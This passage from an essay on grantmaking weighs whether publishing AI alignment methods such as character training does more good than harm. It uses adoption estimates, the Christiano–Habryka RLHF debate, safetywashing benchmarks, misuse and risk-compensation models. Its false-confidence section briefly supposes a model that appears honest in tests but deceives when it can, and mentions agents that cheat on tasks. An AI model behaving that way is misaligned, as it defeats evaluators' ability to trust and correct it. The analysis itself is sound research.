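A system prompt may also be an adequate substitute. In the same draft, prompts worked very well for humor and sarcasm, but did little for the loving persona and failed for the mathematical one. A tutoring firm might be able to make its assistant patient enough with a paragraph of instructions. It would gain more from training if students kept talking the assistant out of its role, or if the base model had weak safeguards, as GLM-5.2 does for cyber requests.

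Suppose 2,000 firms adapt open models, 70% are satisfied with prompts or another substitute, and 5% of the rest would use the release, which leaves 30 firms. If each would otherwise wait 18 months on average, M is 13.3 months. At a safety value of $200 per firm per month, the benefit is about $80,000. If the base models are already so well aligned that each month is worth only $50 per firm, the benefit falls to about $20,000. A funder should therefore test the method against a good prompt on a few firms' own tasks before assuming that wide adoption would do much for safety.

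### What to measure before and after the grant

A funder can collect much of the missing evidence cheaply if it asks for it in the application.

| When | Indicator | Input it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Letters of intent from named users that give the model, the purpose and a start date | a |
| Before | Each user's plan if the release never appears | p and M |
| Before | A trial in which several intended users run the existing code without help | a |
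| Before | A comparison with a good system prompt on the users' own tasks | p and s |
| After | Studies and products that used the released method or models | a |
| After | Failed and abandoned attempts, with reasons | a and s |
| After | The date when a comparable public alternative appeared | M |
| After | A lab's report on whether a finding held for its private model | t, and so s |

Letters of intent are easy to sign, so the funder should give more weight to a letter that commits a named engineer for a month than to one that expresses general interest. The funder should also contact a few potential users whom the applicants didn't choose.

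After the release, the funder can count the models that people build from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, as family trees that link each model to those it came from. A similar search would find public descendants of the released models but miss private ones. It could also exaggerate use, since the hobbyist with 47 training runs could have uploaded 47 models. The funder should count separate users and ask a sample of them what they did with the method.

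Before the release, the funder should also write down how many users it expects after six and twelve months. If it expects ten research teams and finds two, it can ask the other eight whether the code failed, their plans changed or they had found a substitute. If the code failed, the funder would lower its next estimate of *a*, while if the teams had found a substitute, its estimate of *p* was too low.

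## What release costs: faster capability, misuse and false confidence

A method that helps a tutoring firm keep its assistant truthful can also help a large company sell a better chatbot, or a fraudster run a more convincing one. Well-meaning developers can also do harm if the method's good results lead them to trust a model too much. All these effects count toward c, the cost of one month's use by a group. Nobody has measured c directly, so a funder has to estimate it from past disputes, small experiments and modelling.

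### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't study how a basic alignment method fails until somebody has built it, and that more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge them.

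Christiano also thought the work had done little to speed up AI. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF added little to profits at the time. As RLHF became more valuable, companies would have adopted it for their own reasons. Safety researchers are also a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to make it more capable, so their accidental contributions should be a small part of total progress.

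Holding RLHF back would also have had a downside. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more suddenly once they noticed their mistake. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, and thought more abrupt progress at the end would cancel most of the benefit of slower progress at the start.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his personal involvement in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

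Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just become the most successful AI product to date and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

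### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka defended it in four steps:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 was roughly $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
2. Investment varies by about 50% between years, or $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50–125 billion, depends on how well AI products do.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of the product-related part, which seemed reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

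Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5% under that definition. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of the ChatGPT release. Christiano estimated 1–4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion, on the broad definition | About $10 billion |
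| Effect of 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than one if the increase lasts a single year | 3–5 times as much per dollar, because more of this money aims directly at very powerful AI |
| Effect of the whole ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks, including a small chance that it changed the race much more |
| RLHF's share of that effect | Small, with no figure given | At least half |
| Would others have supplied RLHF? | Yes, by the time it mattered commercially | Doubtful |

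Much of the difference in weeks comes from the multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks, and Habryka's concern about the race accounts for the rest.

Both ranges describe ChatGPT, so a funder interested in RLHF must multiply them by RLHF's share. Half of Habryka's range is 4–8 weeks. If Christiano's small share were one tenth, his 1–4 weeks would become about one to three days. The midpoints of these results differ by a factor of 24, because the estimates of ChatGPT's effect differ about fivefold and the estimates of RLHF's share differ by another factor of five. The $10 billion, which much of the argument was about, does not contribute to this gap.

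The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is poor. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and trained a similar model, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and that training on highly rated answers is itself close to RLHF.

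Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, seemed to support the other side. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable." Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF.

A third commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but prevent many more bad ones. That would fit both cases. RLHF would then also matter commercially even if it barely changed average scores, because a company may decide whether to launch a product based on its worst answers.

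Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods RLHF was supposed to make possible needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. An early release can do its full harm while much of its safety value arrives years later.

### Whether someone else would have published anyway

Christiano thought Habryka's estimate needed a very large correction for replaceability. If another company would have launched a similar chatbot six months later, ChatGPT moved some AI investment forward by six months rather than adding $10 billion. Christiano also noted that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good anyway.

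Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stopped if colleagues had argued that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. An RLHF team at a company with no ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence, but Habryka knew of no capability-focused lab besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system. Habryka excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. A funder can apply the same standard. If the only groups likely to publish a method are former colleagues of the applicants, they are weak evidence that strangers would have found it.

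*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to the whole line of argument. Conjecture argues that few researchers work at the frontier, so even obvious ideas can go unused. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the game AI Dungeon. Conjecture adds that small early gains can have large effects later because progress is often exponential for a time.

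If capability doubles every year, a one-time gain of 1% brings any later threshold forward by about five days, whether the gain comes now or in three years. This weakens the argument about exponential growth, because an early gain saves more time only if it also raises the growth rate. An obscure improvement to training code probably wouldn't raise it, but a popular product can by attracting investment, which is why Habryka's claim about the race matters so much.

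Conjecture also calls the argument "dangerous decision theory", because many researchers could each use it to excuse a small acceleration, and these would add up to a large one. It wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, since people already gain money and prestige by finding excuses to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to ignore the chance that others will publish, and to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field."

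The discount for replaceability, 1 − f in the earlier formula, shrinks a release's benefit as well as its harm, so it can't turn a harmful release into a good one. A funder who applies the discount to the spillover but not to the diffusion will overestimate the release's net value.

Funders who decide separately can still cause a net loss together when each grant has benefits that another group's publication would not provide. Suppose three foundations are each considering a grant for the same method. Releasing it would do $600,000 of net harm, however many of them pay. Each grant would also train researchers, which the foundation values at $170,000. Each foundation thinks each of the other two has an independent 50% chance of paying, so there is a 75% chance that the release will happen anyway. It therefore counts only a quarter of the harm, or $150,000, and expects a net gain of $20,000.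 All three pay, and together they get $510,000 of training and cause $600,000 of harm, a net loss of $90,000.

Whether a foundation should discount the harm from releasing work that someone else would publish anyway depends on why they would publish it. If a company has announced a release date, or an open developer with its own money has nearly finished the same code, the foundation's reasoning won't affect the outcome, so it can discount the harm fully. If the other likely publishers are foundations and safety groups that read the same arguments, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so the foundation should choose the rule it would want all of them to follow.

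In many cases, both an independent actor and a like-minded one might make the same release. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an independent company will publish and, separately, a 50% chance that a like-minded foundation will pay for the release. If the release would do $400,000 of net harm, discounting for both chances leaves $140,000, while discounting only for the company leaves $280,000. The second figure is better if the foundation is likely to make the same decision as the funder.

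A very large funder should think in terms of policy even when it acts alone, because it will see many similar proposals and applicants will adapt to what it pays for. Thinking this way can favor openness, because if every funder refused any method with some commercial use, outside researchers might lose most of the methods they need.

### Benchmark scores with and without the method

A funder can learn more about spillover by having applicants test the method before release. In the basic test, the applicants train one copy of a model with the method and another copy with an equal amount of ordinary data, then run the same benchmarks on both. The second copy needs the ordinary training because even a neutral constitution can change a model's behavior, as the project on five personality traits found.

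Small effects are hard to detect. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A true gain of one point could easily be missed. Comparing two models question by question makes the estimate more precise, as does repeating the training several times.

The tests also have to cover the right abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes methods aimed at ten alignment failures, but checks capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. It acknowledges that the methods may harm capabilities it did not measure. The methods could also improve those capabilities. For character training, a funder might add tests of long agent tasks, persuasion and work in languages other than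 English.

The capability a model loses when a method makes it safer is often called a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial documents to a model's early training data to improve its later behavior. It reports only a marginal effect on general capability, and notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple and barely reduce performance. A low tax therefore raises the chance that developers use the release (a), which increases both the safety value and the spillover. If the method improves capability, the tax is negative and c rises as well.

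### Commercial value

Benchmarks can miss what customers pay for, as the argument about Sydney suggests. A funder could get a better test by randomly assigning users to one of the two models for a few weeks, without telling them which one. It could then compare how many users return, which answers they prefer, and how often each model produces something that would embarrass the company. It could also ask two or three product managers whether the difference would change a launch date.

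A funder can use the figures from the RLHF dispute to roughly estimate c from revenue. If a company earned $10 million from the method and reinvested all of it in AI, the investment would bring powerful AI forward by less than ten minutes at Christiano's rate of less than one week per $10 billion, or by about two hours at Habryka's rate of 8–16 weeks. Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together expect to spend about $1.6 billion on AI safety in 2026, or $31 million a week. If a funder valued a week's delay at that amount, the $10 million investment would cost up to about $30,000 at Christiano's rate and about $370,000 at Habryka's.

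Both figures could be far too low for a funder who thinks an extra week is worth much more than a week of current safety spending. They are probably too high in other respects. AI investment has grown much larger since 2023, so $10 million is now a smaller share of it, and Habryka's rate includes the effect of a race that only an unusually successful product could start. Some of the revenue would also come at the expense of rival chatbot companies, which would then have less to invest.

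### Whether safety scores only track capability

Applicants may report that their method improves a safety score, but this is weak evidence of a safety gain if the score also rises whenever a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this problem was.

They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe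 on that test.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that judges prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
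| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The top three safety benchmarks in the table correlate even more strongly with the capability score, so they are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. They recommended reporting the correlation with capability for each new safety benchmark, and warned that researchers seeking grants have a reason to present capability work as safety work.

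Later work shows how easily such correlations mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Accuracy on safe and unsafe records together had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a knowledge test. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 in the first nine models.

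Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 in 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The choice of headline score can also mislead. A program that called every R-Judge record unsafe would score 0.69 on the official measure, higher than five of 21 real models that could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

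*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured in the way Ren and colleagues suggest, stays below a limit. Applicants would find a clear limit harder to dispute than a reviewer's impression. But the correlation measures how closely benchmark scores track capability across many models, so it is weak evidence of what one method does to one model. A project could do well on a safety benchmark that is uncorrelated with capability and also make models much better at coding.

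Combining the correlation with the two-copy test is more informative. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of general capability comes with 0.8 points of truthfulness. If a method raises capability by two points and truthfulness by five, capability would account for 1.6 points of the truthfulness gain. The other 3.4 points are better evidence of a safety effect, while the two-point capability gain belongs in c. The funder should choose the tests before seeing any results, or let someone independent choose them, so that applicants can't select the most flattering ones.

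### Misuse of the method

Alignment methods make a model behave as somebody intends, and that person may have bad intentions. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that the same methods can therefore serve censorship and manipulation. Methods based on written principles are especially flexible because the user can change the principles without collecting new human ratings. For example, the open version of character training used one procedure to produce both the "flourishing" persona and the "misaligned" one.

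Some governments already use alignment methods to control information. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that if future AI surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work and reliably did what its operators wanted, a small group could use it to take power. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches need not. They list robustness, methods for controlling AI, and good governance among the approaches that could reduce the danger.

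Neither argument shows that one more release would do much harm. Chinese developers who must follow the censorship rules can already train models to refuse, so their p is close to one. A government can also block foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Simple instructions may be enough for some purposes. For example, changes to xAI's Grok that reflected Elon Musk's political views apparently came from its system prompt.

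The groups most likely to gain are those that can run training code but couldn't have written it, such as fraud rings or political consultancies. A trained persona would often serve them better than a system prompt because it is harder to talk out of its role. A suspicious fraud victim who asks awkward questions puts a chatbot under much the same pressure as the break-character test does.

For a rough estimate, suppose 200 fraud groups use chatbots, 90% are satisfied with system prompts or another substitute, and 20% of the rest would use the release, which leaves four groups. If their average wait would otherwise be nine months, M is 8.4 months over a 24-month horizon. At $5,000 of extra harm per group per month, the cost is $168,000. The number of groups and the monthly harm are guesses, and a funder should ask fraud investigators about both. A funder should list rare but enormous harms,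 such as large-scale manipulation of an election, separately in the estimate because an average over fraud groups would hide them.

Knowing how developers train safeguards can also help people remove them. It may reveal which requests the training covered and how deeply it changed the model. Ball and Hackemann note that post-training changes a model less deeply than pretraining does, and that later training can undo those changes.

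The harm added by publishing a safeguard recipe depends on the model. Publication would add little to the danger from an open-weight model, because anyone who has the model can already retrain it, and some of these models, such as GLM-5.2, have weak safeguards to begin with. It could add more for a closed model, whose attackers otherwise have to guess how its safeguards work. But publication also lets other researchers find and repair weaknesses in the safeguards.

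Removing safeguards isn't always harmful. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks protect freedom, just as private networks help people get around internet censorship. They still think society needs alignment research, because models without safeguards can help criminals and have reportedly contributed to suicides. A funder should therefore distinguish attackers who would remove protections against serious crime from users who want information a government has suppressed.

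### False confidence

A partial solution can increase risk even if it works as described and nobody misuses it. A developer that sees better safety results may launch a model sooner, give it more freedom or check its work less often. The overall risk depends on both the chance that the developer deploys the model and the chance that deployment leads to disaster:

R = d × r

where d is the chance of deployment and r is the chance of disaster if it happens. A method that cuts r from 20% to 16% removes a fifth of the danger. If it also raises d from 20% to 50%, R doubles from 4% to 8%. With that cut in r, the method lowers overall risk only if d rises by less than a quarter.

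*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect formally. Two states race to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology, and one has a lead. In each period, either state can wait and learn more, deploy the most capable version it can build, or sometimes deploy a weaker, safer version. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how bad it is to lose to the other side.

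In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and a weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows how the two states behave while one is ahead, depending on how risky the most capable version is.

| Chance that deploying the most capable version causes a disaster | What the states do in the safest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most capable version they can |
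| About 17–20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up |

A safety advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would raise the overall risk of disaster, because both states would stop waiting and deploy their most capable versions. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, because neither state could become less cautious. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation and limits the finding to cases where competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

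When enmity between rivals is higher, making the technology safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk, because rivals who are desperate to win will deploy a dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers that it is sometimes better not to share a safety result until it is good enough to reduce risk substantially.

The model is about states and weapons, so we can't infer anything about chatbots from its thresholds. The states in it also know the true risks, and they take more risk because the technology has become safer. A falsely confident developer underestimates the risk, which can do more damage. Suppose a developer will launch a model only if it believes the risk of doing so is below 10%. The true risk is 20%, and the developer knows it. A new method lowers the true risk to 16%, but excellent test results lead the developer to believe it is 8%. The developer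 launches the model, and the risk from it rises from zero to 16%.

Character training could give a developer false confidence. The released personas were easy to recognize in chat but much weaker when the models sent emails as agents. A firm that had seen only the chat results might give an assistant trained to be honest access to customers' accounts. A method could be more dangerous still if it made a model look honest in every test, but the model deceived people when it had a real chance to.

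There are good replies to this worry. Large companies already sell agents that cheat on some tasks, and competition gives them strong reasons to continue. If they would deploy anyway, d hardly changes and a lower r is a clear gain. Researchers can also publish a method's failures along with its successes. Keeping the method private would prevent outsiders from finding failures that its inventors missed.

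Christiano answered a similar criticism of RLHF, that it hides problems and gives people a false sense of security. He argued that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the problems directly. He also thought it unrealistic to expect visible flaws to force companies into deeper solutions.

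These replies are weaker for a small developer that would rely on the published results than for frontier labs, which mostly have their own version of the method and their own tests. The funder could ask several small developers what they would launch, or stop checking, if the method performed as well as the applicants expect. If most would launch the same product with the same checks, false confidence adds little to c. If several would give their assistants new powers, the funder should estimate the harm from those powers separately and add it to the cost for small developers.

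## A worked estimate and how uncertainty changes it

Suppose the university group asks for $100,000 to publish its character-training recipe for large models, with code, data and instructions, and no other funder would pay for it. The table applies the formula for V to this grant, and every number in it is an illustrative guess. One unit of value is $40,000, which makes a month of use by all safety researchers worth $60,000, as in the earlier example with 40 teams.

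| Group (all figures illustrative) | p | a | M | s | c | Extra months of use, (1 − p) × a × M | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.15 | −0.6 |
| Capable open developers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Small developers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | +1.35 |
| Safety researchers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 6.24 | +8.11 |
| People who would misuse the method | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1.35 | −2.7 |
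| Total before the cost of the grant | | | | | | | +4.2 |

The total is about $166,000, or $66,000 after the cost of the grant. The inputs are plausible for these reasons:

- Frontier labs: Most of them probably have the method (p = 0.9). A lab that lacks it might not bother with an outside version (a = 0.5) and could build its own within months (M = 3). A better-behaved product has some safety value (s = 2), but faster progress costs more at the frontier than anywhere else (c = 6).
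- Capable open developers: Outsiders can't tell whether these companies have the method or would want it, so p and a are both 0.5. An average wait of nine months gives an M of about 8. Because so many people use their models, their s of 3 is the highest in the table, but they also compete with the frontier labs (c = 4).
- Small developers: Few have trained a character of their own (p = 0.1), but most would keep using system prompts (a = 0.2). The others might have to wait two years without the release (M = 15). Their base models already behave fairly well (s = 1), and the main cost is some misplaced trust (c = 0.5).
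- Safety researchers: A few teams have already adapted the method to larger models (p = 0.2), and the response to the small version suggests that many others would try this one (a = 0.6). An average wait of 18 months gives an M of 13. The s of 1.5 comes from the example with 40 teams, and some findings might help a product team (c = 0.2).
- People who would misuse the method: Few have it (p = 0.1), and few would go beyond simple instructions (a = 0.1). Those who did might otherwise wait two years (M = 15). Their use has no safety value (s = 0), and the fraud and manipulation would cost 2 units a month (c = 2).

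Whether $66,000 is enough depends on what else the funder could do with the money. GiveWell (2026) sets a minimum for its grants and may, for example, require them to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. If an alignment funder's other grants typically produce $2 of value per dollar, this one falls short, because it should produce at least $200,000.

### Inputs that could reverse the result

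The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the cost of the grant. The last column gives the break-even value, at which the total is zero.

| Input (illustrative) | Original value | Less favorable value | New total | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open developers' c | 4 | 7 | −1.8 | 6.1 |
| Frontier labs' p | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | 0.21 |
| Safety researchers' a | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.29 |
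| Safety researchers' s | 1.5 | 1 | +1.0 | 0.83 |
| Misusers' c | 2 | 6 | −1.2 | 5.1 |
| Small developers' s | 1 | 0 | +1.5 | None above zero |

Break-even values are often easier to judge than the inputs. For open developers, the break-even c is 6.1, about twice their s of 3, so the funder only has to judge whether a month of use would do more than about twice as much harm as good. For frontier labs, c could rise from 6 to almost 34 before the total reached zero, because the release gives them few extra months of use.

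The total depends most on the contribution from safety researchers. Using the p, a and M from the example with 40 teams (0.5, 0.3 and 10.4) reduces this contribution from 8.1 units to 2.0 and makes the total −1.9. Both sets of guesses are defensible.

Guesses about time saved can be far off even when a funder has experience with them. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a grant for a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as a tuberculosis treatment. The staff first assumed the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year. More than a year later, they thought three years was more appropriate. If the estimate of the safety researchers' M were too high by the same factor, the corrected M would be about four months and the total for the character-training grant would be −1.2.

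Changing inputs one at a time can make an estimate look sturdier than it is. Open Philanthropy also describes a grant to develop a handheld test for lead in paint. It expected the grant to produce benefits worth about 6,500 times its cost, and its minimum for funding was about 2,000 times. The grant still met that minimum when staff changed any single input to the pessimistic end of its range. But if the chance of success, the share of countries adopting the test and the share of credit due to its developers are all that pessimistic, the return falls to about 1,300 times the cost.

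The character-training estimate is much more fragile because its total is a small difference between two large amounts, 18.4 units of safety value and 14.2 units of costs. If every s were 13% lower and every c 13% higher, the total would be slightly negative.

### Which inputs deserve research money

Suppose the funder thinks that c for open developers is equally likely to be 4 or 7. Before subtracting the cost of the grant, the release is worth 4.16 units in the first case and −1.84 in the second. The average is 1.16, so the funder would release the work. If it could learn the value of c first, it would release only in the first case, and its expected value would be half of 4.16, or 2.08. Learning c is therefore worth 2.08 − 1.16 = 0.92 units, or about $37,000.

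This amount is called the expected value of partial perfect information. It is "partial" because it covers only some of the inputs and "perfect" because it assumes the answer is certainly right. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes it as an upper bound on the benefit of learning about an input. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth only 0.32 units, or about $13,000.

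With even odds on the two values in the table, learning either the safety researchers' a or the misusers' c would be worth 0.62 units. Learning any of the other three inputs would be worth nothing, because the funder would release the method whatever the answer was. In global health, *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* similarly finds very little value in knowing the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, when choosing among GiveWell's charities.

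Including the cost of the grant changes which inputs matter. The grant costs 2.5 units, so the funder would gain 1.7 units if the frontier labs' p were 0.9 and lose 1.9 if it were 0.3. If those two values were equally likely, the funder would decline the grant unless it could learn more first. Learning p would then be worth 0.83 units rather than nothing, as it was before the cost was included.

An input can also become worth studying because another one is uncertain. Suppose the funder is unsure about both the frontier labs' p and the safety researchers' s. Each has two equally likely values, independent of the other. Before the cost of the grant, the total is negative only if both have their less favorable values. Learning p is now worth 0.50 units, learning s is worth 0.38, and learning both is worth 0.64. Learning both is worth less than the sum of the separate values because learning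 either one is enough to avoid the one bad outcome. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* notes that in other cases it can be worth more than the sum.

The funder should compare these values with the cost of getting an answer. Open developers' c has the highest value in the first set of calculations, but it depends on disputed views about AI competition, and an expensive study might not change the odds. The funder could learn much more about a by spending a few thousand dollars on a trial with a few research teams. Conversations with lab staff about p are also cheap.

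Research is worth more if it informs many decisions. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report that GiveWell spends around $10 million a year on new randomized trials. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown works through a $2 million study with a 30% chance of changing where GiveWell sends $10 million a year for ten years. If it did, the money would go to a program 11 times as cost-effective as cash transfers instead of one 10 times as cost-effective. This difference is small, but it applies to $100 million, so the study is still worth funding. Brown estimates that the study itself is 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

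Studies can also pay for themselves by stopping a program. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a program to encourage seasonal migration, and the results were much weaker than in earlier trials. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the program $5 million a year, according to Brown. An alignment funder that expected ten decisions like the one about open developers could spend up to ten times as much on the answer, or about $370,000.

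Waiting for an answer can also reduce the release's value. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the organization is making faster decisions because transformative AI may arrive soon. In the example where c is 4 or 7, waiting for an answer that is certain to be correct is worthwhile unless the delay reduces the release's value by more than 44%. For a less reliable answer, the funder should accept only a much shorter delay.

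### Errors that the table hides

The formula multiplies averages, which gives the wrong answer if two inputs are correlated within a group. Skilled research teams are more likely to use a release, but they would also have written their own version sooner. Suppose half of the safety researchers have a = 0.9 and M = 7, while the other half have a = 0.3 and M = 19. The averages are still 0.6 and 13, but the group's contribution falls from 8.1 units to 6.2, and the total falls to 2.3. The funder can avoid this error by splitting the group and estimating each part separately.

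Correlation between groups changes the spread of results but not the average, as with the leaks discussed earlier that reach everyone at once. In the example with uncertain p and s, if the two inputs are always favorable or unfavorable together, the average total stays at 0.80 units, but the chance of a negative total rises from 25% to 50%, and the value of learning both inputs doubles to 1.28 units.

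Averages can also hide heavy tails, meaning small chances of extreme values. Suppose open developers' c has a 95% chance of being 2 and a 5% chance of being 102. The average is 7, so the expected total is −1.8, the same as if c were certainly 7. But the release would have a 95% chance of gaining 8.2 units and a 5% chance of losing 192.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when an estimate combines probabilities that are uncertain over several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. The funder should look at the distribution because it shows that ruling out the bad case would be worth far more than any answer discussed so far. But the funder should still consider the average, because it accounts for the rare loss, which could actually happen.

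Some harms are permanent, and monthly costs don't capture them well. Commey gives open releases a separate one-time cost because nobody can recall copied model weights. A published recipe can't be recalled either. The one-time cost covers only permanent losses, since the monthly costs already include ordinary misuse. For the character-training grant, a 1% chance of a permanent loss worth more than about $17 million would cancel the total of 4.2 units. Keeping a method private can also lead to permanent losses, for example if outside researchers would have found a dangerous flaw in time. But a funder that declines to publish can usually do so later.

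The values of s and c also reflect the funder's worldview. Suppose two board members agree about who has the method, who would use it and when. One thinks faster AI development does no harm and sets c to zero for everyone except misusers, which raises the total to 15.7 units. The other thinks the original estimate understated the harm and doubles those same values of c, which lowers the total to −7.3.

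*vop_poc_nz* (2025), a software package for health economics, calculates the loss from deciding by one perspective when another is correct. Here, the foundation loses 7.3 units if it follows the first board member and the second is right, and misses a gain of 15.7 units if it follows the second and the first is right. The calculation doesn't determine which board member is right.

Value weights can change a lot when a funder looks for evidence. In 2019, GiveWell valued preventing a young child's death 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. A survey of people like those its programs serve gave figures of 143 and 318, depending on the method, and GiveWell raised its own figure to 100 in 2020, as Brown reports. A similar change to s or c could easily reverse the sign of an alignment funder's total.

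Double counting is easier to fix. A standard example, from the National Library of Medicine, is counting a surgeon's time as a cost when the fee for the operation already includes it. In the character-training estimate, open developers' s includes the benefits to everyone who downloads their models, and many of those people work for small developers. If that figure already includes small developers' gain, the funder should remove their separate 1.35 units, which lowers the total to 2.8.

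Funders can also count the same benefit several times if each takes full credit for joint work. For the lead test, Open Philanthropy gave only 10% of the credit to developing the method and left the rest for the regulators and advocates who would use it.

### How much weight the total deserves

Commey tested how far the results of a release model depend on the numbers that go into it. The model compares four policies:

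- controlled access through the provider
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

With Commey's starting assumptions, early access for defenders narrowly beat release with safeguards. Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, in 2,048 combinations spread across chosen ranges. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. The assumed amount of casual misuse made a large difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

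Commey repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs. Controlled access won in 7.7% of the combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, nearly matching release with safeguards (33.4%). The increase came from widening the ranges, without any new evidence. Commey warns that the shares are not probabilities. Even the widest ranges left some inputs fixed, including the discount rate.

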